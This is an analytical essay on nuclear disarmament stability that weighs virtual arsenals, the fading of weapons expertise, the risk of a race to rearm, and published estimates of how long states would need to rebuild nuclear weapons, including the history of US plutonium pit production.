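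Schelling was also wary of de-alerting because it gives an enemy more targets. A missile with its warhead attached is one target. If the warhead is stored some distance away, an enemy can disable the weapon by hitting the missile, the store or the road between them. A state that has to build its warheads first offers still more targets. But critics who cite the race to re-alert also need to count the danger of false alarms, which is much smaller for states with nothing ready to launch.

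### Why factories might not deter

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons had kept the peace and that a virtual arsenal could not. In *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, Waltz (1997) disputed Schell's line about factories deterring factories. As Ford quotes him, "Only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence." A state with weapons can threaten to punish an attack at once, but a state with a factory can only threaten to make the means of punishment later, which Waltz called "deterrence one step removed".

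The delay in rebuilding weapons matters most if an aggressor wants something small. Waltz revived a Cold War scenario called the "Hamburg grab", in which an attacker seizes a city before its opponent can mobilise. By the time the victim has rebuilt its weapons, the attacker has settled in, and the victim would have to threaten nuclear war to recover one city. Some experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they similarly feared that an aggressor could plan an attack to finish before the victim's weapons were ready. Ford concedes that deterrence with real weapons also copes poorly with small seizures of territory. The scenario counts against virtual arsenals, but their disadvantage compared with real ones is probably smaller here than Waltz implied.

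Waltz also expected governments to worry constantly about falling behind in the speed of rebuilding. Ford (2011) called this a "racing race" in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, a talk at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. States would choose warhead designs they could assemble quickly and make components ahead of time. Those that could not keep up might improvise and build weapons that were unsafe to handle. Ford thought it essentially impossible to equalise rebuild times, because countries differ in their old designs, delivery vehicles and plants. If he is right, Schell's agreed level of readiness would be very hard to maintain, because a treaty can set the same rebuild time for every country but cannot easily stop engineers from finding short cuts.

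Waltz preferred small arsenals to abolition. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he argued that states could cut to very low numbers without changing their military relations, provided that each could still retaliate after a first strike. Going from there to zero, in his view, would change those relations radically. The National Interest's *A TNI Classic* recalls his warning that abolition would remove the weapons he credited with 65 years of peace and make major war possible again. Michael Quinlan, a senior British defence official who did much to shape his country's nuclear policy, also preferred a few small arsenals to a disarmed world in which several states could rebuild their weapons. Keeping small arsenals avoids the race to rearm, but it leaves some risk of nuclear war every day and would require most countries to accept permanently that a few others have the bomb.

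### A game with two states

A simple game shows when fear alone could start a race. Two disarmed states each decide whether to keep to the agreement or rebuild, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and show how much each outcome is worth to the state deciding.

| | The other state holds | The other state rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state rebuilds** | 3 | 2 |

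Each state does best if both hold, with a payoff of 4 compared with 3 for rebuilding alone. But holding while the other rebuilds is a state's worst outcome, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Let *p* be the probability that one government assigns to the other holding. Holding is then worth 4*p* on average, and rebuilding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. In quiet times a government might put *p* at 90 per cent. Holding is then worth 3.6 and rebuilding 2.9, so it holds. If a crisis lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, holding is worth 2.4 and rebuilding 2.6, so it rebuilds, although neither state has become more aggressive. The fear can also reinforce itself, because if the other government learns of that estimate, it can work out that its rival is about to rebuild, and it should then rebuild too.

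The threshold depends on how bad it is to be late. If a state that holds while the other rebuilds gets 1 instead of 0, holding is worth 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls to one-half. The state in the crisis above, with its estimate of 60 per cent, would now hold. Early warning, well-protected plants and defences against a handful of missiles could all make being late less harmful. But defences could also help a cheat. If the first state to rearm could shoot down the few missiles its rival built later, the rival would lose more by being late. Harald Müller, a German political scientist, has suggested keeping each country's missile defences well below the combined missile strength that other countries could assemble against it. As Ford points out, this would deter a cheat only if the cheat expected those countries to rearm and act together.

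Schelling's worry about war appears in a different cell of the table. Suppose a state is losing a conventional war and could save itself by getting the bomb first, so that rebuilding alone is worth 5 to it. Rebuilding is now its better choice whatever the other state does, even if it trusts the other not to rebuild. Measures that reassure governments can therefore prevent a race that begins in fear, but they would do little to stop a government facing defeat from rebuilding.

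In the model, each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Real governments would usually have some time to watch each other, receive inspectors' reports, negotiate and stop. They could also take partial steps, such as recalling staff without producing anything. Leaving out these options makes the model too pessimistic, but it also leaves out differences in how fast states could rebuild, attacks on plants and other rivals, all of which would make a race more likely. Because the payoffs are made up, the model cannot be used to estimate how likely a race would be.

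### Would the winner strike?

Michael Mazarr, who designed the virtual nuclear arsenal, did not think a race to rebuild would be especially dangerous. He considered it "highly unlikely" that states would adopt doctrines of launching weapons as soon as they were assembled. Ford questions this confidence, arguing that unless the slower state's plants could survive any attack, the faster state would have a strong reason to strike before its rival had weapons too, whatever its doctrine. He adds that advocates of de-alerting usually argue the reverse, that a state under enough pressure to launch on warning will do so regardless of its stated policy.

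The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it, which supports Mazarr's argument. But it had dropped its first two bombs on Japan within weeks of its first test, to end a war already under way, which is the case Schelling feared.

A few bombs might not be worth racing for. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a guest post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accused Schelling of believing that a handful of weapons could rule the world. Bollfrass drew on the writer Ward Wilson, who argues that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, for example, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the fighting ended only when Union forces surrounded the Confederate armies. Bollfrass added that governments which had agreed to disarm would already have accepted this reasoning and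 set up a strong system of conventional enforcement. They would weigh the costs before rearming rather than give in to an urge to strike first.

Wilson is right that Schelling treated the urge to rearm as close to automatic, but the rest of his reply is less convincing. Many historians believe that the bombs helped bring about Japan's surrender, and a government that disarmed for some other reason, or a later government with different advisers, might not share Wilson's view. His argument also weakens the case for weaponless deterrence, because if a handful of bombs is of little use, other states' ability to build a handful in reply is not much of a threat.

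Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and a leading advocate of de-alerting, also saw reason for calm because he expected states to bring their forces back gradually. Once some weapons were ready and others were safe from attack, he thought, they would act as "ballast" and steady the rest of the crisis. He noted that the Soviet Union had apparently raised its alert level in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing. Ford calls the ballast argument an astonishing concession and asks why, if weapons on alert make a crisis steadier, states should take them off alert, let alone abolish them.

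Ford's retort is clever but slightly overstated. Blair could reply that weapons on alert are dangerous in ordinary years, because of accidents and false alarms, but still useful in the middle of a race. His argument doesn't cover the start of the race, however, because ballast helps only once both sides have some weapons, and the sceptics mainly fear the weeks when only one side has them.

### Hidden plutonium and better politics

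In reply to Schelling on hiding material, Müller argues that no government would leave plutonium in a refrigerator or a well, because it would want to protect it from thieves and terrorists. It would need guards and fences, which inspectors could notice. It would also need experts who practised rebuilding, because an unrehearsed team might fail when it mattered, and a group rehearsing a treaty violation is hard to conceal. Bollfrass, too, thought that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough to stay close to a weapon.

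This answers the refrigerator argument well but only partly answers Kahn. Armed guards attract little attention at a military base that already has them, and a state that had hidden finished warheads would need far fewer experts than one that planned to make new ones. A hidden stock would also be most dangerous in Russia or the United States, because no other state could easily force either of them to give it up.

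Müller's broader objection is that Schelling removes nuclear weapons from the present world and leaves everything else, including its politics, as it was. Müller argues that governments that thought a major war likely would never agree to zero and would stop at perhaps 50, 100 or several hundred weapons. If they did go further, they would do so in small steps over many years, with each step making them feel safer. Along the way, they would have settled their main disputes and learned to act together against cheats.

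Müller is surely right that states would not disarm in today's conditions, but the conditions in which they did disarm might not last. Relations between Russia and the West were far better in the 1990s than they are now, and an abolition treaty would have to survive a similar decline. Charles Glaser, an American political scientist and one of the few writers whom Schelling credited with openly questioning the goal of abolition, argued in 1998 that if relations between the major powers are good enough for safe disarmament, their nuclear weapons pose little danger anyway, and that the powers would be safer with the weapons if relations later turned hostile. His second point is hard to answer, though his first undervalues the risk of accidents, which good relations reduce but do not remove.

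By 2011 Ford had moved somewhat closer to Müller's view. He suggested that the stability problem might be "self-solving", because the only political conditions that would make abolition possible might also make planning for rebuilding unnecessary. Otherwise, he thought, the problem might be bad enough to rule out abolition.

Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) agree with Müller that politics should come first. They argue that to prevent nuclear war, governments need to concentrate more on politics than on the number and quality of weapons. But they class abolition as "disarmed competition", in which rivalry continues. Their other two options for nuclear competition are deterrence with measures to stabilise it and deterrence without them. This is a sensible way to frame the choice, since it compares disarmed and armed worlds that have the same rivals.

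Some supporters of abolition point to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits biological weapons even though the technology for making them is widespread and mostly has peaceful uses. Drell and Jeanloz, and separately Acton with two colleagues, cited it as a sign that states could ban nuclear weapons while many of them remained able to build them. Ford replies that the convention has no system of verification or enforcement, that some states have refused to join, and that others have kept programmes while belonging to it. The Soviet Union was the worst offender and ran a huge secret programme for years after signing. The other parties could tolerate the risk of such cheating partly because several of them had nuclear weapons to fall back on, which they would not have under a nuclear ban.

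Ford's own, more basic objection is that if states wanted nuclear weapons only to counter other states' nuclear weapons, nobody would want any once the last one had gone, and there would be no breakout to deter. Anyone who worries about breakout is therefore assuming that some state wants the bomb for another reason. It might fear a neighbour with a much stronger army, and prefer a world of rebuilt arsenals to facing that army without the bomb. Or it might want to dominate its region, and not much mind if former nuclear powers thousands of miles away rearmed in response. In the game, such a state values rebuilding at more than 4 whatever the others do. The others' threat to rebuild would deter it only if they could take away what it hoped to gain.

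### Allies and the spread of capability

The United States currently promises to defend allies such as Japan and Germany with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence. Waltz doubted that a virtual arsenal could support such a promise. He noted that even when the United States had many thousands of warheads, people questioned whether it would use them to defend others, and American officials worried constantly about their credibility. He thought deterrence by latent capability was "shaky" even for protecting a country's own territory, and that it would "find no credit abroad".

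Drell and Jeanloz disagreed, proposing that a state that could not rebuild weapons itself could ally with a former nuclear state that could. They called this "plausible and effective". It is plausible against a slow threat, such as a neighbour that has begun to build a bomb, because the protector would have time to build one too. Waltz's argument is stronger when the threat is a sudden invasion, because the ally would have to hold out for weeks or months and then rely on its protector to risk a nuclear war over territory the enemy already occupied.

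Allies that did not believe a promise to rebuild might prepare to build weapons of their own. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government. The foreign minister, Taro Aso, then said that Japan was "absolutely not considering" nuclear arms, citing her assurance that the alliance would work. In Ford's reading, Japan benefited from its latent capability because American fears that it might use that capability made Washington keener to reassure Tokyo. In a disarmed world, the United States could offer only a promise to rebuild. Japan, which could probably build a bomb within months, might decide that building its own would be quicker.

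Brad Roberts, an American defence scholar who was later responsible for nuclear policy at the Pentagon, feared that preparations to rebuild would spread through what he called "wildfire" proliferation. If the former nuclear powers openly kept the ability to rebuild, other states would see it as a threat and deliberately develop the weapons capability their civil industries had already given them. Their neighbours would then do the same. None of them would have broken a ban on weapons, but a crisis anywhere could then lead many countries to rearm.

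The two-state problem gets worse as more states are involved. Nine states form 36 pairs of possible rivals and 40 states form 780, although most of those pairs would have no quarrel. Suppose a government has four rivals, thinks each is 90 per cent likely to hold, and believes they decide independently. The chance that all four hold is then only about 66 per cent. If a single rival's rebuilding would be as bad for the government as in the first version of the game, this chance is just below the two-thirds it needs. Schell was probably thinking of a few great powers when he expected the balance at zero to be simpler than the Cold War balance.

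Wildfire could also weaken the threat to rebuild. Peter Wilson, who helped develop virtual abolition at RAND, wondered which American president would restart weapons production, except in the gravest emergency, if doing so would immediately bring nuclear capabilities into the open all over the world. A potential cheat could conclude that Washington would hesitate. Wilson suggested limiting deliberate programmes to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. That would contain the spread if other countries accepted it, but many of them already resent this privilege, and they would have little reason to accept it in a disarmed world.

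Ford accepts that much of this spread will happen anyway as civil nuclear technology becomes more common. He therefore thinks that deliberately maintaining the capability to rebuild might be the "least worst" choice for the former nuclear states, despite his objections to it. By contrast, Müller would tolerate virtual arsenals only as a stage on the way to a more genuine zero, because they sustain the belief that nuclear war could come at any time, and because the institutions that maintain them would have an interest in keeping them permanently.

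## The case for letting weapons expertise fade

Some supporters of abolition would let the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons fade. They argue that once a weapons programme closes, few of its staff have reason to practise their skills or teach them. Eventually, a former nuclear state would have to repeat much of the work of building a first bomb. A race to rearm would then take years, longer than most crises last.

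### Skills that end with the work

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi made the case for letting weapons expertise fade in a 1995 article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. They argued that making the weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as publicly available science. Designers and engineers at the American laboratories built up this tacit knowledge over decades of developing and testing weapons. These skills fade without practice, so if the work stopped for a generation, later designers might have all the documents but would still have to relearn the skills by experience.

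Ritchie quotes MacKenzie's comparison with the motor car. In a world without car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive had ever driven and everyone was content with another way of getting about, libraries might still have pictures of cars and repair manuals, but in a sense people would have uninvented the car. The comparison is useful, but this imagined world lacks much more than skill, since it also has no roads, no fuel and no wish to drive.

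In the Carnegie Endowment study, Perkovich and Acton argued that if tacit knowledge is as important as MacKenzie and Spinardi believed, former nuclear states would keep their advantage over other countries only for a "transitional phase", until the last generation of weapons designers, engineers and process workers had died. After that, building a bomb would be as difficult for them as for any other state. They could still do it, but they would have to rediscover some of what they had lost, much as archaeologists sometimes have to reinvent medieval building methods. Inspectors could also worry less about hidden documents, because drawings are much less useful to a state with nobody trained to work from them.

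Governments could shorten this phase by making no new appointments for some years before disarmament and keeping only a skeleton staff to look after the few remaining weapons. If the youngest weapons engineer is 25 when a state disarms and lives to 85, the phase lasts 60 years. If the state had stopped hiring 15 years earlier, the youngest would be 40 and the phase would last 45 years. Both are long times for a treaty to survive. But counting lifetimes probably overstates the problem, since a machinist of 80 who last made a component at 40 could advise a new team but could hardly do the work.

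The former staff would need other jobs in the meantime. Mayhew and colleagues recount that South Africa struggled to employ its weapons scientists, and that 16 former experts threatened to sell sensitive information, though they later admitted they were bluffing to get a better retirement package. American laboratories had more success after the Cold War, when they took on new work such as supercomputing and studies of the human genome. Weapons skills should fade faster in people whose new work has little to do with weapons.

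An official from a non-nuclear state suggested to Mayhew and colleagues that the IAEA should recruit former weapons experts as inspectors. This is sensible, because inspectors have to know what a weapons programme looks like to recognise one. But it means that even states that wanted weapons expertise to fade would probably have to preserve some of it.

### Müller on virtual arsenals

A virtual arsenal would stop weapons expertise from fading, because states would have to keep training staff and rehearsing assembly. Müller, replying to Perkovich and Acton in the Carnegie Endowment volume, called virtual arsenals a bad idea as a fixed end state because disarmament would change the states that went through it. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1986 to admit observers to its military manoeuvres, experts saw that the change was important, but none predicted that the process would end in German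 unification. Disarmament would take a generation or longer, so a plan for permanent virtual arsenals would rest on the fears of today's nuclear states, which are a poor guide to what those states would want at the end.

Müller thought that one of the "two little monsters" such a plan would create was the belief that nuclear war is possible at any time. He hoped that the major powers would come to form a "security community", in which they managed world security together and regarded war with one another as unthinkable. States with virtual arsenals would instead keep preparing for one another to cheat. Each might suspect that its rivals were slightly closer to usable weapons, and he feared that the risk of a first strike could become greater than it ever was during the Cold War.

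The other danger comes from the organisations that would keep the arsenals. Judging by past and present weapons complexes, Müller expected them to demand more money, press for greater readiness and probably favour a return to real weapons. Perkovich and Acton also expected the laboratories and their patrons to fight to keep their plants and staff, whatever the strategic merits. Opposition parties would also press elected governments to promise to rebuild quickly, since voters are wary of disarmament and such a promise is easy to demand. Perkovich and Acton thought such pressures helped explain why South Africa had dismantled its arsenal in secret.

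Müller's point about institutions is persuasive because it does not depend on his hopes for the great powers. It also counts against his compromise of a temporary virtual arsenal, because the same organisations would presumably lobby against any plan to phase it out. But those organisations might be weaker than he feared. Perkovich and Acton noted that weapons establishments already had trouble recruiting and keeping skilled staff, and asked how long they could maintain a virtual arsenal in a world that was giving up its real weapons.

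### What slower rebuilding would change

Fading would help against some kinds of cheating and hurt against others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one state starts a secret programme, and that the others discover it after six months and begin rebuilding at once. If everyone needs three months to build a weapon, the cheat has one before anybody notices. If everyone needs five years, the others have four and a half years to stop the cheat by negotiation, sanctions or force before it has a weapon. If they don't stop it, the monopoly window is six months in both cases, the same as the detection lag.

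Now suppose the cheat kept twenty finished warheads and reveals them in a crisis. Its monopoly lasts until its rivals rebuild, which might take three months if they have kept their expertise and five years if they have let it fade. Fading therefore makes hidden stocks, an old worry of Kahn's, considerably more dangerous, at least at first. The danger should shrink over the decades, because a state that had lost its specialists would have less and less reason to trust that its old warheads still worked. The example assumes that every state loses expertise at the same speed, which is far from certain.

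### Ritchie's account of unmaking

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is mainly about skill. Ritchie extends it to the whole weapons complex, drawing on science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Scholars in this field study how "system builders" create large technical systems by bringing together money, factories, experts, laws and political support. Ritchie argues that a weapons complex lasts only if politicians keep funding it, managers modernise its sites and experienced staff train recruits. If they stop, the complex starts to break down and becomes increasingly hard to rebuild.

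He divides the system into four parts and uses the United States after the Cold War to show how each can weaken.

| Part of the system | How it comes apart | The United States in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Materials, such as plants and tools | Governments close, convert or demolish them | The closure of the Rocky Flats plant ended production of a submarine missile warhead, and one estimate put the time to move its work elsewhere at 12 years or more |
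| Skills | Specialists retire, change careers or die without training successors | The weapons laboratories struggled to attract and keep senior staff, who had few chances to practise the full range of design and production work |
| Meanings, or shared beliefs about what the weapons are for | People come to see the weapons as unnecessary or shameful | The Soviet threat that had justified the arsenal disappeared |
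| Institutions | Governments merge, shrink or abolish them | The Pentagon cut or downgraded senior nuclear posts, and nuclear work became a poor route to promotion |

The parts of a weapons complex depend on one another, and unmaking begins when the links between them break. Ritchie borrows a distinction between "weak" and "strong" decline. In weak decline, production has stopped but the parts survive, as when a factory is mothballed and its former workers live nearby. A government could reconnect the parts fairly easily. In strong decline, the parts are gone. The government has demolished the factory, the workers have died, and hardly anyone remembers how the parts fitted together. Recovery is still possible but very difficult. In these terms, a virtual arsenal is an attempt to keep a weapons complex in weak decline forever.

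Closing plants and losing skills make a state less able to rearm, but its intention to rearm also depends on what nuclear weapons mean to it. Ritchie regards stigma as the most complete change in that meaning. A British government could in principle bring back slavery, but it is hard to imagine the social changes that would make it acceptable. He hopes that nuclear weapons could become equally unthinkable. This is the most speculative part of his framework. American officials did lose interest in nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but their interest returned once relations with Russia and China worsened.

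Unmaking also requires new institutions and technical methods, which Ritchie calls the "governance of termination". To end nuclear testing, for example, governments had to create a monitoring network, a treaty organisation and new ways of checking old warheads. A body that supervises closure has its own staff and budget, and could become a useful counterweight to the arsenal-keepers who worried Müller. Ritchie still expects strong resistance, because nuclear weapons become embedded in military doctrine, national identity and a country's sense of its standing abroad.

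### Three American cases

No established nuclear power has ever disarmed, so Ritchie tests the framework on three partial cases. The first is the set of changes in the table. They were gradual and mostly unplanned, and critics at the time complained of "self-imposed structural disarmament". Congress ordered a series of reviews, and the government acted to stop the decline. The episode shows that a weapons complex can start to deteriorate even while its owner still wants thousands of warheads, and that a rich state can stop the decline. Ritchie thinks the decline would be faster in a country that had agreed to disarm, which is plausible because fewer people would want to stop it.

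His second case is nuclear testing, which the United States suspended in 1992. The following year President Clinton ordered the government to stay able to test within 24 to 36 months of a decision. The test site ran exercises and kept a list of retired staff it could call on. Yet the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded in a 2021 report that the country would struggle to meet that schedule, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a former Los Alamos official, had already written that there was "essentially no test readiness" and that the country would have to reinvent the process.

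Ritchie concludes that we should be cautious about promises to stay permanently ready to rebuild a dismantled arsenal. The US test site is good evidence for this, since the United States had money, a presidential order and every intention of keeping the option of testing open. But it also had a substitute for testing in the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which spent heavily on experiments and computer modelling to maintain warheads without nuclear tests and was partly intended to preserve expertise. A government that relied on rebuilding for its security would probably maintain that ability better than the United States maintained its test site.

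The third case is Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that helped to secure and dismantle parts of the former Soviet weapons complex from the early 1990s. It paid for secure storage and, with related programmes, helped to shut down plutonium reactors and find civilian research for weapons scientists. Ritchie argues that it became possible because American officials started to see Soviet weapons more as a dangerous liability than as a direct military threat. Efforts aimed directly at weapons and materials did better than some of the others. The programme shows that rivals can cooperate to dismantle parts of a weapons complex, but because Russia kept a very large arsenal throughout, it provides little evidence about whether they could dismantle all of one.

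Ritchie also acknowledges that civil nuclear power could preserve some of the relevant skills and plants, and that former weapons staff would remember much of their work for a while. He adds that a simple bomb for an aircraft would be much easier to bring back than a compact, powerful warhead for a long-range missile. Losing expertise would therefore delay a modern arsenal more than a few crude bombs. This is a problem for his case, because in Schelling's scenario the first state to rearm would have needed only a few bombs.

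### Nine measures compared

Mayhew and colleagues make the most systematic attempt to identify which measures would slow rebuilding the most. They rate nine measures by their effect on irreversibility and, for most of them, estimate how long a state would need to undo the measure. They discuss feasibility but do not score it. In the table, "core" means the fissile component of a weapon.

| Measure | Effect on irreversibility | Effect on the time to rebuild | Main obstacles |
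|---|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from delivery vehicles and disable the vehicles | Limited | Fairly easy to undo | Damage to conventional forces |
| Monitor stored warheads and cores | Limited | Easy to undo, but inspectors would notice | Secrecy of storage sites |
| Destroy the cores | Moderate | Months to a year if the factory still works, otherwise years | Protecting secret designs from inspectors |
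| Stop making cores | Moderate | Adds months or years | Possible secret production |
| Destroy or disable the core factories | Significant | Several years | Long-term monitoring, and small hidden workshops |
| Dispose of weapons-usable fissile material | Significant | Adds at least two to five years | Cost, and no agreed method for plutonium |
| Destroy or disable military plants that make fissile material | Significant | Adds about five years, or less with large civil plants | Agreeing what counts as elimination, and checking converted plants |
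| Stop funding weapons laboratories | Significant | No estimate | Very hard to verify |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civil ones | Significant | Adds five to ten years, perhaps more | The end of nuclear power |

These times cannot simply be added together to get a total, because a state could rebuild several things at once. They also apply to ten or more weapons (a few dozen in the last row) rather than to a first bomb.

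In general, the measures that would give other states the most confidence are the hardest to agree on. The last measure in the table is the clearest example. It would delay rebuilding the most, and inspectors could check it fairly easily, because confirming that a known plant has gone is simpler than monitoring what a working one produces. But Mayhew and colleagues do not expect countries that depend on nuclear power to accept it. Monitoring stored warheads would be an easier first step once states had agreed to disarm, but would do little by itself to slow rebuilding. Destroying the core factories looks like the best compromise in the table, because rebuilding would then take several years and civil industry does not need the factories.

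The fading argument depends most on closing the laboratories, the measure for which Mayhew and colleagues give no time estimate. They consider design expertise critical to rapid rearmament, but note that universities, private companies and civil laboratories would continue related work, which inspectors could not monitor reliably. They also report a worry that a state that had openly closed its laboratories might be more tempted to start a secret programme than one that knew it could reverse course. In their view, losing a generation of experts would slow rebuilding and might lead to a more primitive design, but a government with enough time and money could recreate the knowledge.

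Mayhew and colleagues also consulted officials from three of the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and from 14 non-nuclear states. One of the nuclear states would accept a political promise as enough assurance that laboratories had stopped weapons work. But two of the three said that states would not trust that such laboratories had converted to peaceful research without international monitoring, and the non-nuclear states were almost evenly divided on the question. The sample is small, but it suggests that governments would want somebody to check that expertise was fading, and there is no good way to do that.

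### The dispute over the word "irreversible"

In 2000, NPT members adopted irreversibility as a principle of disarmament, one of 13 practical steps, and they reaffirmed it in 2010. Ford, in his New Paradigms Forum essay, calls the word dishonest. He expects building nuclear weapons to be "vastly easier" the second time, because everyone now knows they are possible and many people understand the basics. He thinks it makes no moral sense to demand something no government can achieve.

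The usual reply is that irreversibility is a matter of degree, an idea that predates his work. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London verification centre VERTIC, treated irreversibility as a scale and suggested that "unarmed" might be a better word than "disarmed" for a state without nuclear weapons. Near the top of their scale is a state that has disposed of its weapons-usable material, closed or converted every plant that could make more, and given up its nuclear delivery vehicles. It could still rearm, but the work would be slow and expensive, and other states would probably notice.

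Ford accepts that rearming can be more or less difficult but objects that "irreversible" sounds absolute, which is a fair point about language. He is only partly right about how much easier the second attempt would be. Knowing that a bomb is possible removes the greatest uncertainty that faced the first builders, but a country would still have to train machinists and build an enrichment plant. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, does give him some support. Mayhew and colleagues note that it produced the first weapons in about four years with almost no nuclear infrastructure or earlier knowledge. A rich country that had forgotten everything could presumably do about as well if it tried as hard, which puts a rough limit on how long the loss of expertise could delay rearmament.

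The more important disagreement is whether slower rebuilding is desirable at all. Ford thinks that some reversibility makes states safer and more willing to cut their arsenals, as the American reserve of stored warheads did after the Cold War. He also suspects, but does not claim to have shown, that the United States encouraged the present Russian and Chinese build-ups by shrinking its production complex so far that it could not quickly match them. Both countries have other reasons to want more weapons. His examples also come from a world where every major power is still armed. They are good reasons for one state not to let its expertise fade alone, but they do not show what would happen if all states did so under an agreement.

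Ford's argument is stronger when he discusses the countries that have given up weapons or weapons programmes. Argentina and Brazil replaced their military governments with democracies before they ended their nuclear rivalry, and South Africa disarmed as apartheid was ending and the communist threat it feared was receding. In each case the wish for a bomb weakened long before the skills could have died out. Ritchie, who counts shared meanings as part of a weapons complex, would probably agree that the change of mind mattered more than any loss of skills.

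## How long rebuilding would take

Published estimates of how long a state would need to rebuild nuclear weapons range from a few days to more than ten years. In 1984, Schell's readers were already arguing about whether a month was realistic. Those who argue for letting expertise fade assume that rebuilding can be made to take years. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the state has kept, what kind of weapon it wants and how many.

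### The slowest step

A state that rearms can do many of the necessary jobs at the same time, so the slowest job and any work that has to follow it determine how long rebuilding takes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs 10 months to obtain fissile material and 24 months to re-equip a component factory and train its staff. Once it has both, it needs another 3 months to make its first weapons. Preparing aircraft takes 12 months and can happen alongside the other work. The first weapons are ready after 24 + 3 = 27 months, 15 months after the aircraft.

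If inspectors doubled the time needed to get fissile material to 20 months, the first weapon would still be ready in month 27. If the state had kept its factory and staff, the rebuild time would fall to 10 + 3 = 13 months. If it had also kept the material, it would have a weapon after 3 months but no aircraft to carry it until month 12, so the aircraft would be the slowest job. A disarmament measure therefore adds to the rebuild time only if it lengthens the slowest job or makes another job even slower. Real programmes tend to take longer than this kind of sum suggests, because the jobs compete for the same experts and a fault in one can delay the others.

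How long rebuilding would take also depends on what the weapons are for. Ford thinks a planner would first have to settle "reconstitute what, and how many of them?", and in 2010 he could find almost no serious work on that question. A handful of crude bombs would be enough for a government that wanted to threaten a few cities, but destroying an enemy's buried weapons plants would require accurate missiles and compact warheads, which take much longer to rebuild.

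### Three starting points

The best real example of states with components in store is India and Pakistan before they openly tested weapons in 1998. Ford quotes James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, as saying in 1993 that both could assemble weapons very quickly, and that having assembled weapons differed little from being able to assemble them within a few days.

For states without components, the most useful official figures come from the dispute over Iraq in autumn 2002. The US National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the collective view of American intelligence agencies, and a British government dossier both estimated how long Iraq would need to build a nuclear weapon with and without fissile material from abroad. Mayhew and colleagues also estimate the time needed by states that have had an arsenal before.

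| What the state has | Time to rebuild | Who estimated it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Components in store | A few days | Woolsey, 1993, for India and Pakistan |
| Components in store | Days or weeks | Mazarr, 1997, for a few dozen weapons under his own design |
| Fissile material but no components | Several months to a year | American intelligence, 2002, for a first Iraqi weapon |
| Fissile material but no components | One to two years | British government, 2002, for an Iraqi weapon, if Iraq also obtained other essential parts abroad |
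| Fissile material but no components | Months to a year with a working component factory, otherwise years | Mayhew and colleagues, 2025, for ten or more weapons |
| Neither | Five to seven years | American intelligence, 2002, for a first Iraqi weapon |
| Neither | At least five years for the material alone | British government, 2002, for Iraq without effective sanctions |
| Neither, and no military plants to make material | About five years more than if the plants had survived, or less with large civil plants | Mayhew and colleagues, 2025, for ten or more weapons |

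Woolsey was describing two real programmes, but Mazarr was specifying how quickly his proposed arsenal should respond, and the RAND design's figure of months was also a target. Neither target has been tested, because no disarmed nuclear state has ever rebuilt its weapons.

The American agencies' estimates for Iraq could be too long or too short for a former nuclear state. Such a state would probably be quicker than Iraq, which had never built a bomb. But the agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had already restarted its programme, so their estimates were probably too short even for Iraq.

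Estimates of rebuild time still differ far more between starting points than they do for any one starting point. A state with stored components could rebuild weapons in weeks, one with only the nuclear material in about a year, and one with neither in about five years. Schell's hope of rebuilding in a month was therefore reasonable only for states that kept components, or at least kept the material along with factories and staff in working order. Perkovich and Acton's estimate of at least several months fits states with only the material, since their disarmed state would still have its nuclear material, though it would have to take it while inspectors were monitoring it.

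### Plutonium cores

The best-documented restarts are American. The plutonium core of a warhead, called a pit, is the part the United States has had most trouble making again. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Pit Production*, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the country's cores from 1952 to 1989.

Production stopped in 1989 because of pollution at the plant, partway through a run of cores for the W88, a submarine missile warhead. The Cold War was ending, and officials saw no urgent need to replace the plant. They changed their minds after the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1992. To check the W88 without tests, the laboratories had to remove some cores from the stockpile and examine them, so they needed new cores as replacements.

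Los Alamos took on the job. According to Ford, who interviewed experts there, it was much harder than they had expected, even though only a few years had passed. The laboratory had to develop some methods from scratch and follow health and environmental rules that Rocky Flats had never had to meet. It delivered its first core in 2003. The new core differed slightly from the old ones, and the W88's design left little room for differences. The laboratory could not run a nuclear test to check whether these differences mattered. The core passed its quality review only in 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped work. One expert told Ford that they had managed it after ten years, but wondered whether they could do it after 20 or 50.

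The United States then stopped production again. Los Alamos made 31 cores for the W88 between 2007 and 2011, according to Liang (2026), *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, an article for the Arms Control Association. In 2011 a dangerous mistake in handling plutonium led to the shutdown of the laboratory's plutonium building for several years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, approved the first core of a new programme on 1 October 2024. This 13-year gap is in some ways more striking than the first, because the country still had the building and the plutonium, and had made cores recently.

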